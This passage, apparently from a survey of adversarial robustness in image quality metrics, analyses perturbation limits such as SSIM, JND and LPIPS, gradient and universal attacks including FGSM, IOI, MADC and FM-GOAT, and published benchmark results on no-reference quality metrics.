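Here μₓ and μᵧ are the average pixel values of the two patches, σₓ² and σᵧ² are their variances, and σₓᵧ is their covariance. The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the fraction stable when the other terms are close to zero. For 8-bit images, C₁ = (0.01 × 255)² ≈ 6.5 and C₂ = (0.03 × 255)² ≈ 58.5. Wang and colleagues compute SSIM in an 11 × 11 pixel sliding window and average the results over the image. An SSIM limit sets the minimum allowed value of that average.

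The ±8 noise shows how much SSIM depends on the image. Assume that the noise averages zero within a patch and is uncorrelated with it. The average then stays the same, so the luminance part of the formula equals 1. The covariance σₓᵧ equals σₓ², and the variance of the noisy patch is σₓ² + 64. That leaves

SSIM = (2σₓ² + C₂) / (2σₓ² + 64 + C₂)

- On a flat patch, such as clear sky, σₓ² is 0 and SSIM is 58.5 / 122.5 ≈ 0.48.
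- On a strongly textured patch with a variance of 2,500, SSIM is 5,058.5 / 5,122.5 ≈ 0.99.

A norm would give the same size in both cases, because the perturbation is the same. A norm also doubles when the perturbation doubles, but the shortfall from a perfect SSIM of 1 does not. Doubling the noise to ±16 multiplies this shortfall by about 1.6 on the flat patch and 3.9 on the textured one.

This gives an attacker a reason to move the perturbation into textured areas. In an image that is half flat and half textured, with the variances above, noise of ±8 everywhere gives an average SSIM of 0.73, ignoring windows that straddle the border. Putting noise of ±11.3 in the textured half only keeps the PSNR at 30.1 dB but raises the average SSIM to 0.99. This roughly matches human vision, since texture hides noise. But the result on flat patches depends heavily on C₂, and Wang and colleagues call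 their settings for the constants somewhat arbitrary.

SSIM also falls very little when brightness changes. Adding 8 to every value of a flat patch with an average of 128 gives an SSIM of 0.998, whereas adding ±8 noise gives 0.48. Both changes have the same l∞, l0 and PSNR. Wang and colleagues showed the effect by distorting a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210. SSIM was 0.99 after a brightness shift and 0.92 after a contrast stretch, but 0.71 after blurring and 0.69 after JPEG compression.

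They also searched for the highest and lowest SSIM possible at a fixed PSNR. Starting from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30, they followed the gradient of SSIM up or down and rescaled the perturbation to keep the MSE at 2,500, a PSNR of about 14 dB. SSIM rose as high as 0.93 and fell as low as −0.54. A PSNR floor therefore barely limits SSIM at that level of distortion.

Averaging SSIM over windows can hide local damage, as averaging over pixels does in PSNR. The single pixel changed from black to white falls inside only 121 of roughly 188,000 windows, so the average SSIM stays above 0.998 whatever the values in those windows.

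Implementation details can also make SSIM insensitive to some changes. Zhang and colleagues convert images to greyscale before computing SSIM. With the usual conversion weights, raising red by 20 levels and lowering green by 10 changes the grey value by only about 0.1, so a visible shift in colour barely affects the score. In their tests on compressed images, Wang and colleagues averaged the pixels in 2 × 2 blocks before computing SSIM. This averaging removes a fine checkerboard perturbation of +8 and −8, so SSIM stays at 1.

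### Staying within an SSIM limit

No simple formula gives the closest image with an SSIM of at least, say, 0.9. One option is to subtract a penalty from the attack's objective. The penalty that Zhang and colleagues use applies to any difference from the original, however small. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, propose one for LPIPS that is zero inside the limit and grows in proportion to the excess outside it. For an SSIM floor of S, the same idea gives

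maximise |f(x′) − f(x)| − λ · max(0, S − SSIM(x′, x))

The attacker must find a λ large enough to keep the image inside the limit, but not so large that the attack hardly moves the score. Laidlaw and colleagues adjust λ as the attack runs. Zhang and colleagues found that a smaller λ usually makes the perturbation less visible, but with exceptions, so they couldn't rely on the binary search that works for classifiers. They instead tried a fixed list of values, with up to 200 gradient steps for each. They also began each run by adding random changes of at most one level, because SSIM peaks when the two images are identical, so its gradient there is zero and gives no direction.

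More simply, the attacker can multiply the whole perturbation by a factor between 0 and 1, using bisection to find the factor at which the image just meets the SSIM floor. Such a factor always exists because SSIM is 1 when the factor is 0. But the result may be far from the best allowed image. In the half-flat image, meeting a floor of 0.9 this way shrinks the ±8 noise to about ±3.8 everywhere. An attacker who left the flat half alone could meet the same floor with noise of about ±35 in the textured half.

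Ran and colleagues rejected SSIM as their limit because it requires a time-consuming gradient computation. That objection is fair for attacks that follow gradients, but their own attack tries random changes and keeps those that help. It could compute each candidate's SSIM without a gradient and reject any candidate below the minimum.

### JND limits: a separate bound for each pixel

The thresholds in a just noticeable difference (JND) limit reflect two properties of human vision. People notice relative changes in brightness more than absolute ones, so the smallest visible change is larger on brighter backgrounds. Detail also masks nearby changes, so a model might set a threshold of 2 levels in a clear sky and 12 on a brick wall.

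An attack stays inside by clipping each change to its own threshold:

δᵢ ← min(max(δᵢ, −mᵢ), mᵢ)

A proposed change of 6 becomes 2 in the sky and stays 6 on the wall. Like the l∞ clip, this gives the closest allowed image. (If the condition is strict, as in Yang and colleagues' definition, the change has to stop just short of mᵢ.)

Many small changes can form a visible pattern even if every pixel stays below its threshold, so Yang and colleagues are wrong to treat every such perturbation as invisible. If an attacker raises the left half of a clear sky by just under the threshold and lowers the right half by the same amount, the step between them is almost twice the threshold and runs down the whole picture. The model Yang and colleagues use predicts one threshold per pixel, and they apply it to red, green and blue alike, which is another weakness because an attacker can push the channels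 in opposite directions.

The thresholds are also uncertain. Wang and colleagues point out that most visibility experiments use simple patterns such as spots, bars and gratings, and that nobody knows whether the results extend to complex photographs. Zhang and colleagues write that researchers have tested JND models only on simple perturbations, and that the models may also have adversarial examples.

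Yang and colleagues measured the visibility of their perturbations with SSIM and LPIPS. The average SSIM between attacked images and originals ranged from 0.867 to 0.901 across four metrics and two datasets. Values this far below 1 don't settle whether the changes are visible, because noise of only ±3 levels on a flat patch also gives 0.867. On the LIVE dataset, the attack by Korhonen and You, which has no JND limit, also had an SSIM of 0.867. Its LPIPS distance was 0.186, more than twice that of the JND-limited attack on any of the four metrics. The JND limit therefore appears to help when visibility is measured with LPIPS, but it makes little difference to SSIM.

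### Does a perceptual limit guarantee invisibility?

The argument for a perceptual limit starts from an ideal. Laidlaw and colleagues imagine a true perceptual distance d\*, which measures how different two images look to people, and a threshold ε\* below which people can't tell them apart. A limit of d\* ≤ ε\* would guarantee invisibility by definition. Nobody can compute d\*, so they use LPIPS in its place:

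d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂

Here φ(x) is the list of a neural network's normalised internal activations for image x. An LPIPS limit is therefore an l2 limit on the activations instead of on the pixels.

To test this substitute, they showed pairs of images to online participants. Each image appeared for one second, with a quarter-second blank in between, and the participants said whether the two were the same. The study covered seven kinds of attack on classifiers, each at three strengths, and collected about 14,000 answers. The average LPIPS distance of each group of images correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This is good evidence that LPIPS can compare the visibility of different kinds of attack, including recolouring and shifted pixels. It is weaker evidence that every image under an LPIPS limit will look unchanged, because group averages can correlate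 strongly even if some individual images under the limit are plainly altered.

The main objection to using a learned metric as the limit is that an attacker can fool it, just as attackers fool the target. Ghildyal and Liu showed that changes too small to notice can reverse which of two images LPIPS rates as closer to an original. However, their attacks produce a large LPIPS distance where people see no difference. A limit with that fault would reject some harmless images, which only makes the attacker's job harder. The limit's guarantee fails in the opposite case, when the distance is small but people see a large difference.

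There is reason to expect that error too, because an attack with a distance penalty can improve its objective by lowering the measured distance as well as by moving the target's score. It therefore tends to favor changes that the distance metric underrates. SSIM can underrate a change even without an attacker. Wang and colleagues say that the contrast-stretched boat image is easy to tell from the original, yet its SSIM is 0.92.

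They don't regard that score as a mistake, because SSIM measures quality and the stretched picture still looks good. An attack on a no-reference metric needs people to rate the altered image the same as the original, even if they can see the change. A limit based on quality can therefore suit such an attack without guaranteeing that the change is invisible.

One reply to the objection is to use simpler metrics. Gushchin and colleagues measure how well defences preserve images by combining SSIM and PSNR, which they call simple and robust. PSNR has no learned weights for an attacker to exploit, and its weaknesses, such as the 14 × 14 square, are easy to predict. SSIM is less secure, since Ghildyal and Liu's attacks also overturned many of its judgements. Simple metrics can also be far too strict. Mirroring a picture doesn't harm its quality, but in Gushchin and colleagues' benchmark its combined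 score was 0.55, compared with 1.93 for attacked images that no defence had altered. They acknowledge that the score is unsuitable for such transformations.

The other option is to ask people whether they can see the change. This is too slow to do during an attack, but people can screen the results afterwards, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Viewers saw the original and altered images for one second each, with a grey screen for half a second in between. In the images that passed, nearly all the changes were smaller than 4 levels out of 255. However, an image could pass even if viewers spotted the difference a quarter of the time, and they might have noticed more with a longer look.

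Every image had to pass the same check, so the limits can also be roughly compared. The table gives the R robustness scores of four no-reference metrics under attacks with four different penalties. A lower R means a stronger attack. CORNIA scores images using a learned collection of typical patches, Ma19 is a small neural network, and DISTS is a learned full-reference metric that compares structure and texture.

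| Target metric | l∞ penalty | SSIM penalty | LPIPS penalty | DISTS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRISQUE | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| CORNIA | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Ma19 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| UNIQUE | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

SSIM allowed a stronger attack than l∞ on all four targets, although the gap for BRISQUE was small. The learned metrics allowed even stronger attacks on CORNIA and UNIQUE, but weaker ones than l∞ on BRISQUE. Perceptual penalties probably help because they let an attack make larger changes where viewers won't notice them. But the experiment was small, and the l∞ attacks used a different kind of gradient step from the others, which may account for part of the difference.

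## White-box attacks that follow the metric's gradient

An attacker who can compute the gradient of a metric's score still has to decide how far to change the image along that gradient and how to keep the image looking like the original.

### One step along the gradient

The simplest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues devised for classifiers. Close to the original image x, a small perturbation δ changes the score by about

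f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σ gᵢδᵢ

where gᵢ is the gradient for pixel value i. Under an l∞ limit, each δᵢ can be anything from −ε to ε. The sum is therefore largest when every value moves by the full ε in the direction of its own gradient:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇f(x))

The predicted gain is ε · Σ |gᵢ|, which adds up many tiny effects. A colour image of 299 × 299 pixels has 268,203 pixel values. If changing each one by one level moves the score by 0.00001 points, changing all of them by 10 levels should add about 26.8 points.

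To attack quality metrics, Antsiferova and colleagues replace the classifier's loss with J = 1 − f(x)/range, where f(x) is the metric's score and the range is the difference between its highest and lowest scores on a dataset. Lowering J raises the score. Dividing by the range puts the gradients of different metrics on a similar scale, but this doesn't affect FGSM, which uses only the signs of the gradients.

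### Repeated steps, random starts and momentum

Iterative FGSM (I-FGSM) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient before each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇f(xₜ)))

Here α is the step size, and the clip keeps every change within ε. In the benchmark by Antsiferova and colleagues, ε is 10 levels out of 255 and the attack takes ten steps of one level each. The steps can't add up to more than 10 levels, so the clip to ε has no effect.

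Projected gradient descent (PGD) is I-FGSM with a random starting point inside the perturbation limit. Different starting points can lead to different peaks in the score, so an attacker can run PGD several times and keep the best result. Antsiferova and colleagues left PGD out of their benchmark because it is so similar to I-FGSM.

The momentum version, MI-FGSM, adds earlier gradients to the current one:

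mₜ = ∇f(xₜ) + ν · mₜ₋₁

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(mₜ))

A larger ν gives older gradients more influence. Momentum can carry an attack past small bumps in the score, but here plain I-FGSM shifted the scores of 13 of the 15 metrics further than MI-FGSM did. This is probably because older gradients pull each step away from the current gradient, which the attacker can compute exactly.

A variant called AMI-FGSM sets ε separately for each image, at 1/NIQE, where NIQE is an older no-reference metric that gives good images low scores. Its results are almost identical to those of MI-FGSM, probably because the benchmark gives both attacks ten steps of 1/255 each on a 0–1 pixel scale. These steps can change a pixel by at most 10/255, which exceeds 1/NIQE only if NIQE is above 25.5. Ordinary photographs score far lower, so the limit has no effect on them.

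### Why one large step can lower a score

FGSM lowered the scores of HyperIQA, while I-FGSM raised them a great deal. Antsiferova and colleagues measure this with a signed energy distance, which compares the distribution of scores before and after the attack:

E = ± √(2 ∫ (F(s) − G(s))² ds)

F(s) is the share of images that score at most s before the attack, and G(s) is the share after it. E is positive if the average score rose and negative if it fell. For HyperIQA, E was −0.406 under FGSM and 1.366 under I-FGSM.

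The most likely cause of the reversal is overshoot, although the benchmark doesn't include an explanation. The gradient predicts the score accurately only close to the original image, and FGSM changes every pixel value by 10 levels at once. Suppose that the score along the FGSM direction is 50 + 3t − 0.4t², where t is the size of the change in levels. The initial slope is 3, so the linear prediction for t = 10 is a score of 80, but the actual score is 40. An attack that moves one level at a time and recalculates the gradient after each step reaches 55.6 at t = 4, where the slope is negative, and then changes direction. In a real image, it can also reverse the change to some pixel values while continuing with the others.

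The noise itself may contribute to the fall in the score. FGSM changes nearly every pixel value by the full 10 levels, which gives a PSNR of about 28 dB, and a good metric should penalise noise that strong. I-FGSM leaves less noise wherever its steps partly cancel.

Results for another metric, Linearity, support the overshoot explanation. FGSM lowered Linearity's scores on the 1,000-image NIPS 2017 set, with an E of −0.158. *Fast Adversarial CNN-based Perturbation Attack on No-Reference Image Quality Metrics* (Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin, 2023) reports a separate experiment on images from the same set, in which a single step with a learning rate of 0.001 raised Linearity's scores by about 6%. That step is about a quarter of a level if it uses the gradient's sign.

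Random cropping may also make HyperIQA a poor target for FGSM. The benchmark lists it among HyperIQA's input steps, so the attack may follow the gradient for one crop and then be scored on another. That would weaken a one-step attack more than a ten-step attack, but it wouldn't explain why the score falls.

### Perturbations trained in advance

A universal perturbation avoids computing a gradient for each new image. Antsiferova and colleagues tested three ways to make one:

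- The cumulative method takes one gradient step on each training image and averages the resulting perturbations.
- The optimised method treats the pattern itself as a set of trainable weights and adjusts it to raise the average score over batches of images.
- The generated method trains a neural network to turn random noise into a pattern, then saves one pattern for later use.

Averaging works only if different images need similar changes. If a pixel value should rise in half of the training images and fall in the other half, the average change is close to zero. This may be why the cumulative method barely affected MDTVSFA, with an E of 0.005, while the optimised pattern reached 0.756. On Linearity, the two methods performed similarly (0.972 and 1.022). Generated patterns were weaker than optimised ones on most metrics, but the comparison is uneven because the generated patterns were limited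 to 10 levels and the optimised ones to 25.

Shumitskaya and colleagues optimised a universal pattern for PaQ-2-PiQ that achieved 70% of the gain of a separate gradient attack on average, but much less at low amplitudes. At an amplitude of 0.02 on a 0–1 pixel scale, the pattern added 4.2 points to the score and the separate attack added 28.2. At 0.6, the pattern added slightly more than the separate attack (79.1 points against 77.8), but changes that large ruin a picture. The pattern is therefore least competitive at the hard-to-see amplitudes that an attacker most needs. Shumitskaya and colleagues also scaled the pattern by local contrast, which made it almost invisible in an example image and still raised the score.

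Their results for robust metrics also depend on image size. In their tests on full-HD video, SPAQ, a metric trained on smartphone photos, was the most stable of seven. SPAQ also resisted attack on full-HD video in the later benchmark, where the strongest optimised pattern lowered its scores (E = −0.875). But on frames of 448 × 256 pixels, the pattern raised them greatly (E = 2.586).

FACPA, the attack that Shumitskaya and colleagues introduced in 2023, adapts the perturbation to each image without computing a gradient for it. The attacker trains a network G to take an image and produce a perturbation:

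x′ = x + ε · tanh(G(x))

The tanh function returns values between −1 and 1, so the perturbation always stays within ε, which was 10 levels out of 255. The network is a U-Net, which compresses an image and then expands it again. Shumitskaya and colleagues trained one network for each target metric on 10,000 images, using the gradient of the metric's score. The table compares this attack with a universal pattern and two gradient attacks that the next part explains.

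| Attack | Gain on Linearity | Gain on VSFA | Gain on MDTVSFA | GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal pattern | 22.9% | 22.0% | 29.4% | 11 ms |
| FACPA | 32.0% | 30.6% | 40.3% | 15 ms |
| Korhonen and You, ten steps | 21.0% | 41.7% | 39.3% | 992–4,750 ms |
| Zhang and colleagues, ten steps | 26.1% | 30.9% | 47.9% | 1,590–5,980 ms |

FACPA beat the universal pattern on all three metrics and took only 4 ms longer. Its advantage over the gradient attacks is less certain, because those attacks used a learning rate of 0.001, so their ten steps probably changed pixel values by much less than FACPA's 10 levels. At equal perturbation size, the gradient attacks might have beaten FACPA on all three metrics.

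### Putting the perturbation where people won't see it

FGSM changes a clear sky as much as a brick wall, although noise is much easier to see in the sky. Korhonen and You multiply the gradient by a map m of local detail before each step:

x′ ← x′ + α · (m ⊙ ∇f(x′))

The symbol ⊙ means that each gradient value is multiplied by the map value at the same position. The map comes from Sobel filters, which measure how sharply brightness changes horizontally and vertically across a 3 × 3 block. It is zero in a flat area and large at an edge. Taking the sign after applying the map would restore full-size steps wherever the map isn't exactly zero.

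The map can limit the attack's strength by leaving too few pixels to change. Shumitskaya, Antsiferova and Vatolin (2024), in *IOI*, make this criticism and propose a different map. IOI, short for "invisible one-iteration" attack, starts with a single FGSM step and filters the result in two ways:

1. It converts the images to frequencies with a Fourier transform and restores the original's strongest components, typically the largest 5–7%. In photographs, these are mostly the low frequencies that carry broad shapes and shading.
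2. It multiplies what remains of the perturbation by a map w, based on the standard deviation of each 3 × 3 block divided by its mean. The map is zero in very smooth areas.

Shumitskaya and colleagues write the final image as a sum of three parts, but the sum simplifies to

x′ = x + w ⊙ H(ε · sign(∇f(x)))

where H removes the components that the first step restores. IOI is thus an FGSM perturbation with its broad patterns removed and its visibility reduced in smooth areas.

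The largest pixel change also has a proven upper bound, but the bound is too loose to be useful. If the FGSM signs resemble random noise, it is roughly 250 times ε for a 299 × 299 image.

The IOI paper tested every attack with one iteration and adjusted the strength of each rival until its score gain matched IOI's, so that only visual quality was left to compare. In a crowdsourced study with 685 participants, people preferred IOI's videos to those from earlier attacks. The one-iteration limit suits an attacker who needs speed, but it puts some rivals at a disadvantage. The attack by Zhang and colleagues protects image quality with a penalty whose gradient is zero at the first step, so with one iteration the attack is the same as FGSM.

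### Penalties and projections

At each step of the attack by Zhang and colleagues, the gradient of the score pulls the image towards a larger error, and the gradient of the penalty pulls it back towards the original. The attacker has to tune the weight λ that balances the two for each image.

MADC removes the need for λ by moving only in directions that leave the constraint unchanged. The name comes from maximum differentiation competition, a method that Wang and Simoncelli published in 2008 for comparing two metrics by changing one score while holding the other fixed. Let g₁ be the gradient of the target's score and g₂ the gradient of the mean squared error. The attack moves along

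p = g₁ − ((g₂ᵀg₁) / (g₂ᵀg₂)) · g₂

The subtracted term is the part of g₁ that points along g₂. The remainder, p, is perpendicular to g₂, so a very small step along p changes the score without changing the error.

The gradient of the mean squared error points in the same direction as the current perturbation δ, so δ can be used as g₂. In an example with two pixel values, δ = (3, 1) and g₁ = (2, 4). Both g₂ᵀg₁ and g₂ᵀg₂ equal 10, so p = (2, 4) − (3, 1) = (−1, 3). Moving by a tenth of p changes the perturbation to (2.9, 1.3) and raises its squared length only from 10 to 10.1. A small correction along g₂ removes this increase. At the original image, g₂ is zero and the formula would divide by zero, so the first step must be handled separately.

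Antsiferova and colleagues describe MADC in this way, but their pseudocode differs in two ways. First, it takes the sign of p before moving, and sign(p) is generally not perpendicular to g₂. In the example, moving by a tenth of sign(p) lowers the squared length from 10 to 9.62. Second, it corrects the image only when the root mean squared error exceeds 10 levels. The listed settings, eight steps of 0.001 each, can change a pixel value by at most about two levels, so the correction never happens. MADC's fairly weak results in the benchmark may therefore be due more to small perturbations than to the method itself.

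### FM-GOAT: several constraints at once

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of No-Reference Image and Video Quality Assessment Models* (2025) introduces FM-GOAT, the "frequency-masked gradient orthogonalization attack", which extends the projection to any number of constraints. The paper uses the l2 norm, SSIM and LPIPS as constraints. An attacker can accidentally fool one of these measures while raising the target metric's score, but is less likely to fool all three.

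Each constraint has its own gradient, J₁, J₂ and J₃. These are not perpendicular to one another, so subtracting the projection onto each of them separately gives the wrong answer. With constraint gradients (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0) and a score gradient of (1, 2, 3), separate subtraction leaves (−1.5, 0.5, 3), which is perpendicular to neither. FM-GOAT first turns the constraint gradients into perpendicular directions, using the Gram–Schmidt process:

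b₁ = J₁

bₖ = Jₖ − Σ (projections of Jₖ onto b₁, …, bₖ₋₁)

p = ∇f − Σ (projections of ∇f onto every bₖ)

In the example, b₁ = (1, 0, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1, 0), so p = (0, 0, 3), which is perpendicular to both constraints. The attack also multiplies the perturbation by a mask whose values are large around edges and texture, and it stops before any step that would break a limit.

The projection removes little of the useful gradient. After projection, the gradient kept 70–90% of its size and had a cosine similarity of 0.85–0.92 with the original. In a test on Linearity, the three constraints together cut the LPIPS distance by 54% and the DISTS distance by 30% compared with an unconstrained attack.

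At equal visual damage, FM-GOAT raised scores by at least 3–7% more than the other attacks on average. The consistent exception was Zhang and colleagues' attack when DISTS measured the damage. That attack used DISTS as its penalty, and *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* suggests that it may have fooled DISTS as well as the target metric. The viewer study is therefore more informative than the automatic comparisons.

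In that study, more than 350 people compared pairs of images and picked the less distorted one. The study used 35 photographs, attacked with five methods that all targeted the metric TOPIQ. FM-GOAT was the least visible attack, closely followed by Korhonen and You's. The narrow gap suggests that placing the perturbation around edges achieves much of the concealment. Korhonen and You's attack also needs less computation, taking 320 ms for ten steps against HyperIQA, compared with 486 ms for FM-GOAT.

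Attacking video frames separately can make the perturbation flicker, and IOI and FM-GOAT handle this differently. IOI attacks every frame but relies on making the perturbation too faint for the flicker to show. FM-GOAT attacks every twelfth frame. For the frames in between, it blends the perturbations from the two nearest attacked frames, shifting them to follow moving objects. Three frames after an attacked one, the blend is 75% from the earlier frame and 25% from the later one. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* doesn't compare FM-GOAT with IOI, so it is unclear which approach works better.

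### Attacking the scores and their order

The attacks described so far try to raise each image's score as much as possible. In *Beyond Score Changes*, Yang and colleagues also try to scramble the order of a whole set of images. Optimising all the images together would take too much memory, so their attack has two stages.

The first stage works only with scores. Given the original scores s, it looks for target scores s\* that minimise

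SROCC(s\*, s) − λ₁ · Var(s\*) − λ₂ · MSE(s\*, s)

The first term reverses the order and the last makes the score changes large. The variance term spreads the targets out, because the second stage can't hit them exactly. Yang and colleagues give the example of three images with scores of 3, 2 and 1. Targets of 4.99, 5.00 and 5.01 would reverse their order, but if the attacked images score 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98, they keep their original order. Targets of 0, 3.99 and 5.01 leave much more room for error.

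Ranks are difficult for gradient methods because they stay constant until two scores cross, then jump. Yang and colleagues use a smooth substitute, the point closest to −s/β among all weighted averages of the possible rankings, where s is the vector of scores. With two images and β = 1, scores of 1.5 and 0.5 give the ordinary ranks, 1 and 2, while the closer scores 1.2 and 0.8 give 1.3 and 1.7. The ranks change gradually as the scores approach each other, so the attack has a gradient to follow. A smaller β makes the substitute more accurate but leaves fewer useful gradients.

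The second stage moves each image towards its target score s\* with steps like those of I-FGSM:

x′ ← clip(x′ − α · sign(∇(f(x′) − s\*)²))

The perturbation limit was 0.005 on a 0–1 pixel scale, or about 1.3 levels out of 255. On 232 photographs from CLIVE, the attack reduced the Spearman rank correlation between predicted scores and mean opinion scores from 0.868 to −0.716 for DBCNN, from 0.879 to −0.494 for HyperIQA and from 0.827 to −0.439 for MANIQA.

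The results for MANIQA show how much the choice of targets matters. The attack by Zhang and colleagues and the two-stage attack both changed its scores by 29.8 points on average, with an LPIPS distance of 0.004, but the SROCC was 0.141 after the former and −0.439 after the latter.

The attack has its full effect only when the attacker controls every image in the set. A merchant who can alter only a few photos in a search result can't choose target scores for the rest. The attack is better suited to testing a metric's worst case, or to someone who supplies every image in a comparison.

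### The 2024 benchmark

Antsiferova and colleagues' benchmark, published at the AAAI artificial intelligence conference in 2024, was an early attempt to test many no-reference metrics in the same way. It covered 15 metrics and nine attacks: FGSM, I-FGSM, MI-FGSM, AMI-FGSM, the three kinds of universal perturbation, MADC and Korhonen and You's attack. The team trained the universal perturbations on COCO, Pascal VOC and the training part of Vimeo-90k. They tested all the attacks on the 1,000 NIPS 2017 images, short frame sequences from Vimeo-90k, and full-HD video. The paper lists 24 full-HD videos, but its separate results cover only one, "blue sky". The calculations took about 2,000 GPU hours.

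The table gives the average absolute gain over all attacks for seven of the metrics, followed by the signed energy distance for individual attacks. Higher values mean a less robust metric.

| Metric | Mean absolute gain | Optimised universal | FGSM | I-FGSM | Korhonen and You | MADC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANIQA | 0.104 | −0.390 | 0.499 | 1.403 | 0.843 | 0.698 |
| NIMA | 0.170 | −0.024 | 0.258 | 1.203 | 1.041 | 0.959 |
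| HyperIQA | 0.232 | 0.072 | −0.406 | 1.366 | 1.329 | 0.848 |
| CLIP-IQA | 0.256 | 0.632 | 0.398 | 0.836 | 0.812 | 0.823 |
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 0.521 | 0.943 | 0.578 | 1.190 | 0.997 | 0.536 |
| Linearity | 0.683 | 1.022 | −0.220 | 1.284 | 1.204 | 0.816 |
| FPR | 2.591 | 1.705 | 0.682 | 3.344 | 3.018 | 1.703 |

MANIQA's average gain is low because universal patterns lowered its scores, offsetting the large increases from iterative attacks. Against I-FGSM alone, it was the fourth most vulnerable metric. PaQ-2-PiQ was the fourth most resistant to I-FGSM, although universal patterns raised its scores a lot. If the main concern is a careful attack on individual images, PaQ-2-PiQ is therefore a better choice than MANIQA, despite MANIQA's lower average gain.

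FPR, the weakest metric overall, estimates what an undistorted version of the image would look like. Antsiferova and colleagues suspect that this unusual design makes it vulnerable. They also note that robust metrics often crop or resize their input.

The benchmark included no viewer ratings of whether the attacked images looked worse, and it limited most iterative attacks to ten steps to save computation. Its figures are best read as a comparison under one set of conditions, since longer attacks might raise the scores further.

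Moscow State University's website for the benchmark (MSU, 2023) now lists more than 40 metrics, including 23 added in September 2024, some of them full-reference. It still lists nine attacks, so it doesn't cover newer methods such as FM-GOAT. The leaderboard averages its main scores over all the attacks, which can hide differences like those between MANIQA and PaQ-2-PiQ, but it also has separate sections for universal and iterative attacks.

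### FM-GOAT on seven metrics

*Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* tested FM-GOAT on five metrics from the 2024 benchmark and two others, TOPIQ and CLIPIQA+. With SSIM held at 0.99 or above, PaQ-2-PiQ and MDTVSFA were the most robust, with scores rising by 14.6% and 14.9% of their respective ranges. TReS, Linearity and CLIPIQA+ were the least robust. PaQ-2-PiQ had also resisted I-FGSM in the 2024 benchmark.

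Two further tests held the attack's step multiplier constant instead of its visible effect. One used 512 × 384-pixel photographs from the KonIQ-10k dataset, and the other used full-HD videos. In both tests, the SROCC compares each metric's scores before and after the attack.

| Metric | Gain, photographs | SROCC, photographs | Gain, full-HD video | SROCC, full-HD video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaQ-2-PiQ | 10.1% | 0.395 | 13.4% | 0.676 |
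| MDTVSFA | 14.6% | 0.162 | 5.9% | 0.644 |
| HyperIQA | 28.3% | 0.551 | 6.2% | 0.700 |
| TOPIQ | 32.9% | 0.538 | 13.6% | 0.845 |
| CLIPIQA+ | 38.6% | 0.462 | 13.7% | 0.778 |
| Linearity | 39.3% | 0.425 | 2.8% | 0.983 |
| TReS | 74.4% | 0.395 | 24.4% | 0.405 |

A small gain did not guarantee that the images kept their order. MDTVSFA had the second-smallest gain on photographs but the lowest SROCC. FM-GOAT raises some scores much more than others, and images with low initial scores tended to gain the most. These results contradict the assumption by Shumitskaya and colleagues in *IOI* that an attack that only increases scores preserves their correlation with human ratings and so goes undetected. That would be true if every score rose by the same amount.

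Linearity was one of the weakest metrics on photographs but the most robust on full-HD video. *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* attributes this to the way Linearity reduces large images internally. HyperIQA, which shrinks every input to 224 × 224 pixels, also did better on video. But some of this apparent robustness may reflect smaller perturbations, because the attack multiplies the gradient by a fixed number, and the gradient's size varies between metrics and image resolutions. The comparison is also imperfect because the video attack computed new perturbations for only one frame in twelve.

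The paper suggests that smaller, simpler networks may be more robust because they give an attack fewer routes from the pixels to the score. VSFA and MDTVSFA are a counterexample in the 2024 benchmark. They use the same type of feature-extraction network and have nearly the same number of parameters, about 24 million, but I-FGSM gave an energy distance of 2.054 for VSFA and only 1.011 for MDTVSFA. MDTVSFA was trained on several datasets instead of one, so training may matter at least as much as size.

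FM-GOAT's effect on a metric's internal activity was more consistent across the seven designs. The difference between the original and attacked images generally grew with each layer of the network. The score gain also rose with the share of neurons that the attack switched on or off. By the last few layers, attacked images were easy to tell apart from ordinary ones, even though their pixels had barely changed.

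## Unrestricted changes to colour, shape and content

The gradient attacks in the previous section give each pixel value its own small change. An unrestricted attack instead applies a transformation to the whole image, such as a colour filter, and searches for the settings that move the score most. Write T for the transformation and θ for its settings. An attack that raises scores then solves

maximise f(T(x; θ)) − λ · R(θ)

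where R is a penalty on settings that would make the image look unnatural. Some attacks leave R out and count on T to keep the image believable. If T is differentiable, the attacker can follow the gradient of the score back through T to the settings. Individual pixel values can then change by any amount that T allows.

| Attack | What the attacker adjusts | Numbers to adjust for a 512 × 384 image | Targets in published tests |
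|---|---|---|---|
| cAdv | Colour hints, and a mask that marks where they apply | Up to 589,824 | Classifiers, captioning models, no-reference metrics |
| AdvCF | The shape of three colour curves | 12 if each curve has four pieces | Classifiers, no-reference metrics |
| stAdv | How far each pixel moves | 393,216 | Classifiers, both kinds of quality metric |
| Latent attack | The image's compressed form inside a generative model | 12,288 in Stable Diffusion | Classifiers |

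### Recolouring the image

Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, built cAdv on a neural network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the image's lightness, some colour hints, and a mask that marks where the hints apply, and fills in the remaining colours. cAdv leaves the lightness and the network alone. It adjusts the hints h and the mask m by gradient descent, which for a quality metric means

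maximise f(C(L, h, m))

where C is the colouring network and L is the lightness. The hints and the mask together hold as many numbers as the image itself, so the attacker has plenty of freedom. The restriction comes from the network, which learned from real photographs that colour usually stays smooth within an object. Its output can differ greatly from the original without any grain.

Bhattad and colleagues also tried changing the network's weights instead of its inputs. This was easier to optimise but gave unnatural colours. An attack meant to get a picture classified as a golf cart tinted the whole picture green, and one aimed at a species of fish turned a grey road blue.

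Even with the weights fixed, cAdv needs a way to avoid implausible colours. The attack sorts the pixels into eight clusters by colour and measures how uncertain the network is about the right colour for each cluster. It then takes hints from the original colours of the clusters with the least uncertainty. This keeps a road grey but allows changes to an umbrella, which could be almost any colour. The usual setting is 50 hints from four clusters.

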